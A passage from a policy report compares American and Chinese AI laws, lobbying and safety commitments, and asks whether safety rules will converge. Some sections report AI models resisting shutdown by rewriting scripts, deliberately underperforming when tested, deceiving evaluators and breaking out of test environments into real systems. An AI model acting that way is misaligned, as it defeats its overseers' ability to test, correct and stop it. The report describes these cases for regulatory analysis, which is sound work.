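The act's original start date was 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to reconsider it in a special session, which attracted more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Talks between Democrats, technology companies, consumer groups and unions collapsed after five days, and legislators only postponed the start to June 2026 (KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025)). Democratic senator Julie Gonzales told colleagues that they had all witnessed "the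 stunning brunt of AI leverage" (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act. The Justice Department joined the case, alleging that the act was unconstitutional because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting efforts to increase diversity. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported.

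Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. According to the law firm Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the rewrite was probably a response to the lawsuit and to President Trump's opposition to state AI laws. The dates support this, since the same legislature had failed to agree on changes nine months earlier. But CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that lawmakers had been working on a revision since 2024. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, conceded that the first was "pretty aggressive". The lawsuit may have influenced the timing of the rewrite more than its content.

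The replacement applies from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sets out its main duties. A company that uses automated technology to help decide whether someone gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care must tell the person it is doing so. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and offer a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The bill passed 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House.

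Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). This lighter rule is again less like China's, because the Chinese generative AI measures require providers to take steps against discrimination by sex, ethnicity and other traits when they design algorithms and choose training data. Colorado's rights to explanation and human review resemble those in China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets people ask for an explanation of an important automated decision and refuse one made by software alone. But Colorado's 2024 act already included similar rights, so industry pressure did not create that similarity.

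### The drive to override state laws

Companies that dislike state AI laws have also supported efforts to override all of them at once. In late 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium on state and local AI rules. A computer industry association estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, according to S&P Global. Congress had rejected a moratorium that summer. In December House leaders gave up on adding one to the annual defense bill (Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*).

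On 11 December President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force that does nothing but contest states' AI legislation. The order also barred any state whose AI rules are "onerous" from receiving some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while state lawmakers criticized it (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*, 2026). In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the FTC that the agency has no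 such authority, Broadband Breakfast reports.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but would have let them regulate how people use the models. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office listed some of the state laws the draft would displace, including California's law on publishing summaries of training data and the part of its AI Transparency Act on watermarks.

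Hidden labels are among the closest matches between American and Chinese AI rules, and the draft would have suspended the American rules on them. This is the best single piece of evidence that industry's main goal in Washington works against convergence. But industry groups opposed the draft along with unions and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so it was not simply an industry bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

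Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so California's label law would apparently survive. The bill would also impose more on companies than critics of the June draft had expected. The biggest developers would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

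On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. That would give companies much less than they wanted, because each state could still have its own stricter law.

The November elections made this version more likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and gained full control of six more state governments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

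The president is a bigger obstacle. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Hashim thinks Trump might sign anyway after such a defeat, but that is a guess about his mood. Early 2027 also looks optimistic, because congressional leaders haven't yet agreed on which committee should handle AI.

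### Where companies have lost

Companies have not stopped states from passing safety laws. In 2025, California and New York enacted the country's strictest restrictions on AI developers. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors and executives, lost the only competitive race it entered in November 2026, according to Hashim. Companies did win concessions, however. The final version of New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same maximum as in California's SB 53. This made the two laws more alike, as Wu's thesis predicts, but the convergence was between two US states rather than between the US and China.

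Chinese companies have suffered much heavier defeats. Between 2020 and 2022 the government punished its largest technology firms, moving faster than American and European regulators, according to Zhang. The market regulator fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, and the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022. Alibaba's fine was about 182,000 times the maximum fine in the April 2023 draft. In February 2023 officials told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms.

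These cases are strong evidence against the idea that companies control Chinese regulators. They are weaker evidence about AI rules, because regulators imposed the large fines under competition and data laws. The crackdown may have helped AI companies afterwards. Zhang writes that it frightened investors away from consumer technology, and that the government began easing regulation when the economy slowed. Officials had seen strict regulation reduce investment, so companies may have gained influence without having to lobby.

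The later Chinese rules are harder to attribute to industry influence. The companion chatbot measures, for example, became stricter on minors between the draft and the final text.

### Wu's evidence from software, hardware and infrastructure

Wu sorts the laws that govern AI into three layers. Software comes under laws on registration, licensing, copyright, discrimination, privacy and transparency. Hardware comes under patents, subsidies, tax credits and export controls, along with ordinary contract and injury law. Infrastructure, such as data centers, comes under zoning, property, energy and utility law.

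Only the software layer bears directly on whether American and Chinese rules for AI services have grown alike. The freedom Wu finds for developers in both countries is a similar absence of rules, and it has shrunk since both added requirements for labels and companion chatbots. Wu's claim about who enforces the rules is better supported, because both governments rely on platforms to police users, China through its label rules and the United States through the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

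Export controls in the hardware layer are binding, but they restrict trade with the other country and don't protect users. Subsidies and tax credits in the same layer concern investment. The export controls do show the influence of lobbying. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia won permission to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. In November the department tightened its export rules, and members of both parties in Congress wanted stricter ones.

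Most of the infrastructure layer also concerns investment. Zoning and energy law determine where a data center goes and what its power costs, and local governments in both countries compete for data centers. But in November, American voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict them, Hashim reports. Two countries with identical data center policies could still have completely different rules on what a chatbot may say to a child.

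According to Wu, the two governments also respond to each other's moves, and each fears falling behind. This rivalry could lead both to regulate lightly even without pressure from companies, and Zhang sees American chip controls having that effect in Beijing. Companies also use the rivalry as an argument, which makes it very difficult to separate their influence from the governments' own fears.

### Lobbying, standards and shared product designs

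Lobbying has made AI rules lighter in both countries, but there is no reason why it should make them more alike. Companies in each country wanted relief from their own government's plans. American companies lobbied against audits and duties to prevent discrimination, while the 2023 changes to China's rules concerned training data and filing. Companies might still make the rules more alike in other ways.

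Companies are more likely to make the two countries' rules match when they help write technical standards, because a standard fixes details that a statute leaves open. Colorado's 2024 act directed companies to consider an international standard for managing AI risks, ISO/IEC 42001, when they designed their safeguards. China adopted the same standard as a voluntary national one that year. This gave the two countries a common source, but a weak one, because neither required companies to follow it. Colorado's replacement law no longer requires a risk-management program, so it no longer shares that source. For labels, companies worked on separate standards in each country, and the hidden labels ended up in different formats.

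The FRONTIER Act would give standards a larger role by requiring developers' safety plans to incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry approaches, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. If Chinese regulators also relied on international standards for China's most capable models, drafters in the two countries could arrive at similar duties without consulting each other. Much would depend on whether Chinese and American companies sat on the same standards committees.

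Companies can also make products alike by applying one design everywhere, whatever the law requires. This works well between American states but poorly between the United States and China, because few AI services operate in both countries. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in 2023 Apple had to remove about a hundred similar apps from its Chinese store. Companies that do serve both markets often build separate versions, as ByteDance does with its video generators.

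Hidden labels are the most likely exception, because users do not see them and a file can probably carry both countries' versions. A company that added both to every image would not have to work out where each image was going, and its products would meet both laws without a change to either law.

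## The case that safety rules will converge

Most of the rules compared so far deal with harms that people already suffer, such as fake pictures of them or chatbots that keep them hooked, while safety rules deal mainly with harms that have not happened yet. A safety rule here means a duty to test for and limit severe risks from AI, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, that carries out a large cyberattack, or that humans can no longer control. A ban on rumors or pornography doesn't qualify, so the term excludes most of what China's filing tests check.

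*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), gives an optimistic account. It lists four dangers that worry governments everywhere: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that act beyond their operators' control. It adds that governments are settling on the same remedies: a threshold of computing power, tests before release, and reports when something goes wrong. The piece promotes a think tank's proposal for a global compact, which is an incentive to overstate the similarities. Its main point about the dangers holds up fairly well against the texts, but some of its details do not.

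### Where the two countries stood in 2024

Showing convergence requires comparing the two countries at two dates. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best record for the earlier date. It covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including agency rules, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and marked every relevant passage with the risk it mentioned and the method of governing AI it proposed, using categories adapted from a list by CSET, the Georgetown center. They marked 430 passages, 241 of them from Chinese documents.

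They then rated the two countries' agreement on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| | Strong overlap | Moderate overlap | Weak overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Privacy |
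| Ways of governing | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The severe risks come under "dangerous capabilities", which reached only the middle grade for agreement. Agreement was closest on weapons, but the two sides understood the problem differently. The American documents focused on how much more help a model gave an attacker than the internet already did. The Chinese ones tended to treat weapons knowledge as one more kind of forbidden content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, put hazardous chemicals in the same part of its safety benchmark as gambling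 and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 version but not in a later draft. They found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more in the United States.

The weak column fits the case for convergence less well. In 2024, risk assessments and disclosure were among the topics on which the two countries had least in common, and they are the core of the American safety laws passed since then.

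The grades depend on judgment. Two authors graded each topic separately and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not calculate how often its coders agreed. The American sample is also lopsided, because 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch. A major source was President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers also left out state laws, including California's. Their study is a good baseline for 2024 but is of little use for understanding American policy in 2026.

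### What California and New York now require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which it defines by the same thresholds as New York's RAISE Act: 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what the company does about it. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company picks the thresholds and safeguards without needing state approval. But if it breaks its own framework, the attorney general, who alone can sue, can seek up to $1 million per violation, so a voluntary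 promise becomes binding once the company has published it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

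Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly than GCSP's examples suggest. GCSP lists theft of model weights and loss of control, but the statute covers either one only if somebody is killed or injured. If a model broke out of a test and copied files from a hospital's computers without harming any patient, its developer would normally have nothing to report. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

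The main safety duties in New York's RAISE Act, which start on 1 January 2027, closely follow California's, though the act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its penalties are also stricter, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In practice, a company covered by both laws will have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

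There is no comparable federal duty, though the federal government has moved towards testing before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. According to GCSP, the order centers on cybersecurity and explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. The term "loss of control" appears in both SB 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, according to Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior.

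### China's framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

China's closest counterpart is a guide, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a new version every September since 2024. It wrote the latest, published on 14 September 2026, with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

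The framework covered severe risks from the start. Version 1.0 listed the misuse of AI to help make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also left open the possibility that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 paid more attention to knock-on effects, such as those on jobs and ethics, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster's *新闻1+1* program. Wen said version 3.0 concentrates on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, because their actions can now affect the physical world.

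TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest version, treats loss of control as a present problem. One of its five governing principles includes preventing loss of control and calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. The framework lists models that acquire system permissions without authorization, deceive their evaluators, conceal their real abilities or refuse instructions. Its preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop beyond what humans can foresee and control. The framework also commits the authorities to studying shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

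A boxed passage gives examples that the drafters attribute to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

These examples closely resemble American findings. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had rewritten a shutdown script to keep working. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. As with the chatbot lawsuits, Chinese officials took foreign incidents as a warning. In 2024 Chinese documents covered this part of the subject least, so the two countries have moved closer here on paper.

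The framework is not binding. Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, and thought companies would also follow it to win users' trust. Officials quoted in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describe a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. One of them, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology center, acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing for problems such as polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

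In October the framework gained some political backing when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published their opinions on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology. In one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about spreading AI through the economy, they call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. Xi had already used the same formula at a Politburo study session in April 2025. TC260's version of the list, published a month before the opinions, also included laws and regulations.

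The October sentence still matters because ministries and local governments have to take account of a document at that level. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has also called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But his ministry's idea of risk is broad, and includes weapons, espionage and AI-written propaganda that could threaten the Party's rule, according to a summary by the translator David Cowhig, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

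Two of China's binding requirements come close to being safety rules. The first is the filing test for generative AI, though the 31 risks it covers include neither weapons of mass destruction nor loss of control. The second, in force since November 2025, is a CAC requirement that network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and did enough damage, the hospital would have to report it far sooner than a Californian developer would. But this duty depends on the damage to the network, so it would be the same if a human had broken in.

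### Who is covered, which risks, and what the public sees

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds | Developers, service providers and users of AI in general |
| Severe risks | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Much the same | Cyberattacks, deception of evaluators, loss of control; weapons named since version 1.0 |
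| What companies must publish | Safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Much the same | Nothing compulsory |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None that binds |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

US and Chinese texts are most alike in the risks they list. Most of the same dangers now appear in both, which was less true in 2024. Manipulation does not belong on GCSP's list of four shared risks, though. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, and Siddiqui and colleagues found limited recognition of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability in China, where officials worry about public opinion more generally.

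The two countries' rules differ more on which systems they cover. GCSP puts China's threshold for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations, the American figure. A match would be good evidence of copying, since nothing in the technology favors that number. But the governing principles in TC260's latest version grade risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads, without attaching a figure to any of these. The American number came from Biden's executive order, appeared again in the vetoed SB 1047, and remains in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

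The biggest difference is who sees the information. The two American laws make companies publish their plans, so journalists, rivals and researchers can compare them with what the companies do. The Chinese system sends information to regulators, as the algorithm registry does, so a developer could follow every recommendation in China's framework without the public learning anything. Under the American laws, a company could publish a weak plan and still comply fully.

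### Seoul's promises and China's

Companies' promises are more alike than the laws. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 companies that had signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu, the only large-model developer from China. In December, CAICT announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, with 17 Chinese signatories, including Zhipu and DeepSeek.

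In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared the two texts and found similar commitments and sometimes identical language.

| Promise | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Have testers attack models to find severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Be open about what models can and cannot do | Yes | Yes |
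| Set up internal bodies responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Fund research on the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Use advanced AI on global problems | Yes | Yes |
| Set limits on risk and say what happens if a model crosses them | Yes, the central promise | No equivalent |
| Publish a safety framework by a fixed date | Yes, by the Paris summit of February 2025 | No equivalent |
| Secure data and critical infrastructure | Narrower, mainly model weights | More detailed |
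| Take precautions with open-source models | No specific promise | Yes |

Any company might promise to test its products, so each of the five promises at the top would be weak evidence of copying on its own. The repeated wording is stronger evidence, especially since the organizers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. He thinks Chinese officials want an idea to have visible Chinese roots before they accept it. As an earlier example, he cites Beijing's launch of its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a British-led summit in 2023.

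The two missing promises are the ones that would constrain a company most. A company can test a model thoroughly and release it whatever the result, unless it has said in advance which results would stop the release. Singer suggests that such limits looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that its technology crackdown was over. The absence of the open-source clause is easier to explain, since Chinese companies were already strong in models that anyone can download.

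The Chinese document also had state backing. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and the alliance that organized the signing works under the ministry's guidance. The alliance's working groups drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer credits with laying the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This precedent is the best reason to take Chinese companies' promises seriously as a sign of future law. But it comes from rules about online content, which the CAC already wanted to regulate.

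### What Chinese developers have published since

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish frameworks. But when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared leading developers' safety practices in November 2025, it could find no public safety framework for three of them: DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Z.ai was the only Chinese company that had accepted a deadline in Seoul, and by then it was nine months late.

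METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes companies outside the United States, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developers.

The main Chinese exception comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework requires developers to test for extreme risks before release, GCSP notes. The laboratory also tested models from several companies for abilities such as helping with weapons, attacking computer systems, deceiving people and copying themselves, and published results sorting the models into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone.

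That contribution shows that Chinese researchers can run the same kinds of tests as their American counterparts, but an outside laboratory cannot force DeepSeek or Alibaba to stop a release. Companies' own papers had covered less in 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Baichuan, a Chinese developer, reported testing its models' abilities and alignment but not their dangerous capabilities.

The comparison is a little unfair to Chinese companies, because their American rivals now publish frameworks partly because the law requires it. A fair test of voluntary behavior would stop at the end of 2025, when the American companies were already well ahead.

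### What would have to keep the rules growing alike

The evidence so far fits copying and a common source better than the other explanations. The Chinese company commitments and SB 53 both draw partly on the same series of documents. METR says that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023 and that the first developer tried one that September. The Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the 12 frameworks that followed, reports that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. SB 53 does this, and China's commitments reuse much of Seoul's language.

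The Chinese promises and the Californian statute meet the main wording test for a common source, because each resembles the Seoul text more than it resembles the other. California kept the thresholds and the duty to publish, while China kept the testing, the internal bodies and the research. If both countries keep taking text from a common source, their lists of risks and types of test should continue to grow more alike. Standards could be the next such source. SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how it takes account of national and international standards, and TC260 writes standards. But both countries would have to draw on the same standards, and they did not do so for labels.

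A country can copy another's list of dangers without adopting any duty to address them. The borrowing has run mostly from American research and company practice to Chinese guidance, so it depends on Americans continuing to publish. SB 53 helps by legally requiring some of that publication. A Chinese drafter who wants to know how a company decides when a model is too dangerous can now read several answers online. A federal law that replaced the state rules would not necessarily end this, because the FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to produce safety plans.

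Any further convergence may have to come from shared problems. China has tightened its rules after scandals before, including those over couriers and chatbots. For severe risks, the trigger would have to be a serious incident, or a near miss that Chinese officials believe could happen in China. The break-ins described in the latest framework come closest so far, but they have changed the guidance and not the binding rules.

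The CAC could add weapons and loss of control to its filing tests without a new statute, which would in practice make passing those tests a condition of launch. For labels, moving from a draft guide to a mandatory standard took about 19 months, from August 2023 to March 2025. The same interval after September 2026 would end in April 2028. That is probably the early end of the range, because the deep synthesis rules had already required labels for seven months when the label guide appeared, but no rule of equal force yet requires Chinese developers to test for severe risks.

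## The case that safety rules will not converge

The prospect of binding Chinese safety rules around 2028 rests on the precedent of labels, which may be a poor guide. A country benefits from requiring labels whatever its rival does, but it could fall behind if it makes its companies hold back their most capable models and its rival doesn't.

### Why a country might adopt labels alone but not safety rules

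Suppose, using invented numbers, that a label rule is worth 3 to a country because fake pictures fool fewer people there, and that it costs 1 in engineering and enforcement. Neither number depends on what the rival does. Adopting the rule yields 3 − 1 = 2 and not adopting it yields 0, so each country adopts it on its own.

A safety rule that delays or blocks the release of powerful models is also worth 3, and it costs 1 if the rival adopts it too. If the rival doesn't, the cost rises to 4, because the rival's companies use the delay to get ahead. Each country therefore gets 2 if both adopt the rule and 0 if neither does, while a country that adopts it alone gets −1. The remaining payoff is what a country gains by staying out while its rival adopts the rule.

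| A country's choice | Rival adopts | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the label rule | 2 | 2 |
| No label rule | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the safety rule | 2 | −1 |
| No safety rule | 1 or 3 | 0 |

If staying out while the rival adopts yields 1, each country does best by matching the other. Adopting yields 2 rather than 1 when the rival adopts, but −1 rather than 0 when the rival stays out. Both adopting and neither adopting are therefore stable. Each country prefers that both adopt, but neither will adopt alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

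If a country gets 3 by staying out when the other adopts the rule, it does better without the rule whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other adopts the rule, and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. The only stable outcome of this prisoner's dilemma is that neither country adopts the rule, although both would be better off if both did.

In the assurance game, a country's choice depends on the probability *p* that it thinks its rival will adopt. On average, adopting yields 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and staying out yields *p*, so adopting is better only if *p* is above one half. A country that puts the chance at 40% expects 0.2 from adopting and 0.4 from staying out, so it stays out. If its rival makes the same estimate, neither adopts a rule that both want. In the prisoner's dilemma, staying out yields 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p* − 1, so a country stays out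 however likely it thinks its rival is to adopt.

Much of the dispute about AI is over whether staying out is worth 1 or 3. President Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If leading is what matters, a country can gain when its rival holds back, and staying out is worth 3 or more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for "worldwide pacing of the frontier". If the race could end with models that nobody controls, a lead is worth much less, and the value of staying out falls towards 1 or below.

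Amodei's proposal also showed how hard it is to build confidence. He said pacing would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering". An analyst at the research group Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

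### Which safety measures resemble labels

Rules on incident reports are similar to rules on labels. A government that learns quickly that a model has broken into one hospital's computer systems can warn other hospitals, whatever the rival government requires, and writing a report doesn't delay anyone's next model. California's reporting duty and China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents both came months before the US and Chinese governments agreed to alert each other.

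Rivalry makes some safety measures more attractive. A rule requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft also keeps those weights from the other country. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, so American officials would want such a rule even if China had none.

Tests for weapons misuse are an intermediate case. They require specialists and time, and a model that refuses dangerous questions will sometimes refuse a legitimate biologist. A country can still benefit from requiring them, because an attack could kill its own citizens, but the benefit depends on whether its rival tests its models too. Suppose a rule has a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1. If half of the people who would misuse a domestic model could switch to an untested foreign one, the benefit falls to 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If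 four in five could switch, the benefit falls to 0.6, which is less than the burden.

A limit on the pace of training is the clearest example of a safety rule that would set a company back. The company would have to leave a model unfinished, and its rivals would gain the time it lost. The US and Chinese governments have not agreed to any such limit. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same.

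The incentive argument fits past texts fairly well. SB 53 kept lighter duties but left out SB 1047's more burdensome duty to hold back dangerous models. The Chinese companies' commitments similarly left out the promise made in Seoul to set limits in advance. But companies dislike burdensome duties whatever a foreign rival is doing, and Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047's design. Stronger support for the argument would be evidence that officials rejected a rule because of the rival. That evidence exists for US federal policy, since Trump gives China as his reason.

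### Shared worries, different priorities

The title of Reuters' *China, US share AI-control concerns but favour different safeguards* (2026) fairly summarises that September's reporting. The fullest account is *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank focused on technological competition with China. It argues that Americans weigh speed against safety, while the Chinese weigh it against control. Americans ask what a model might do, whether it could escape oversight, and how much evidence a developer needs before releasing it. The Chinese Communist Party's immediate concern is that the spread of AI could weaken its command of information, data and social order.

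SCSP's main evidence is a September essay by China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, who put political security first among six categories of risk. Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and trigger unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology, none of which would slow AI development.

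Translation hides some of the difference, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A call for AI *anquan* may refer to runaway models, rumors, or both.

The same rule can be worth different amounts to each government. Suppose a test of whether a model evades its operators is worth 3 to Washington and 1 to Beijing. If the burden of adopting the test is 1 for Beijing, it gains nothing on balance by doing so, even if Washington adopts it too. A slower release schedule would also make it harder for Chinese officials to meet their AI adoption targets. The State Council's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

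This contrast is somewhat overstated. SCSP acknowledges that China's latest safety framework covers loss of control, and Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, though SCSP asks whose control he means. In the US, the people most worried about loss of control mostly work at AI companies and research groups, not in the White House. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and his June order on early access to models centers on cyberattacks. The two governments' priorities may be closer than the two countries' debates, since both governments want fast growth and fear misuse by outsiders. If so, they are more likely to both neglect loss of control than to adopt opposing rules on it.

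### Rules that outsiders cannot check

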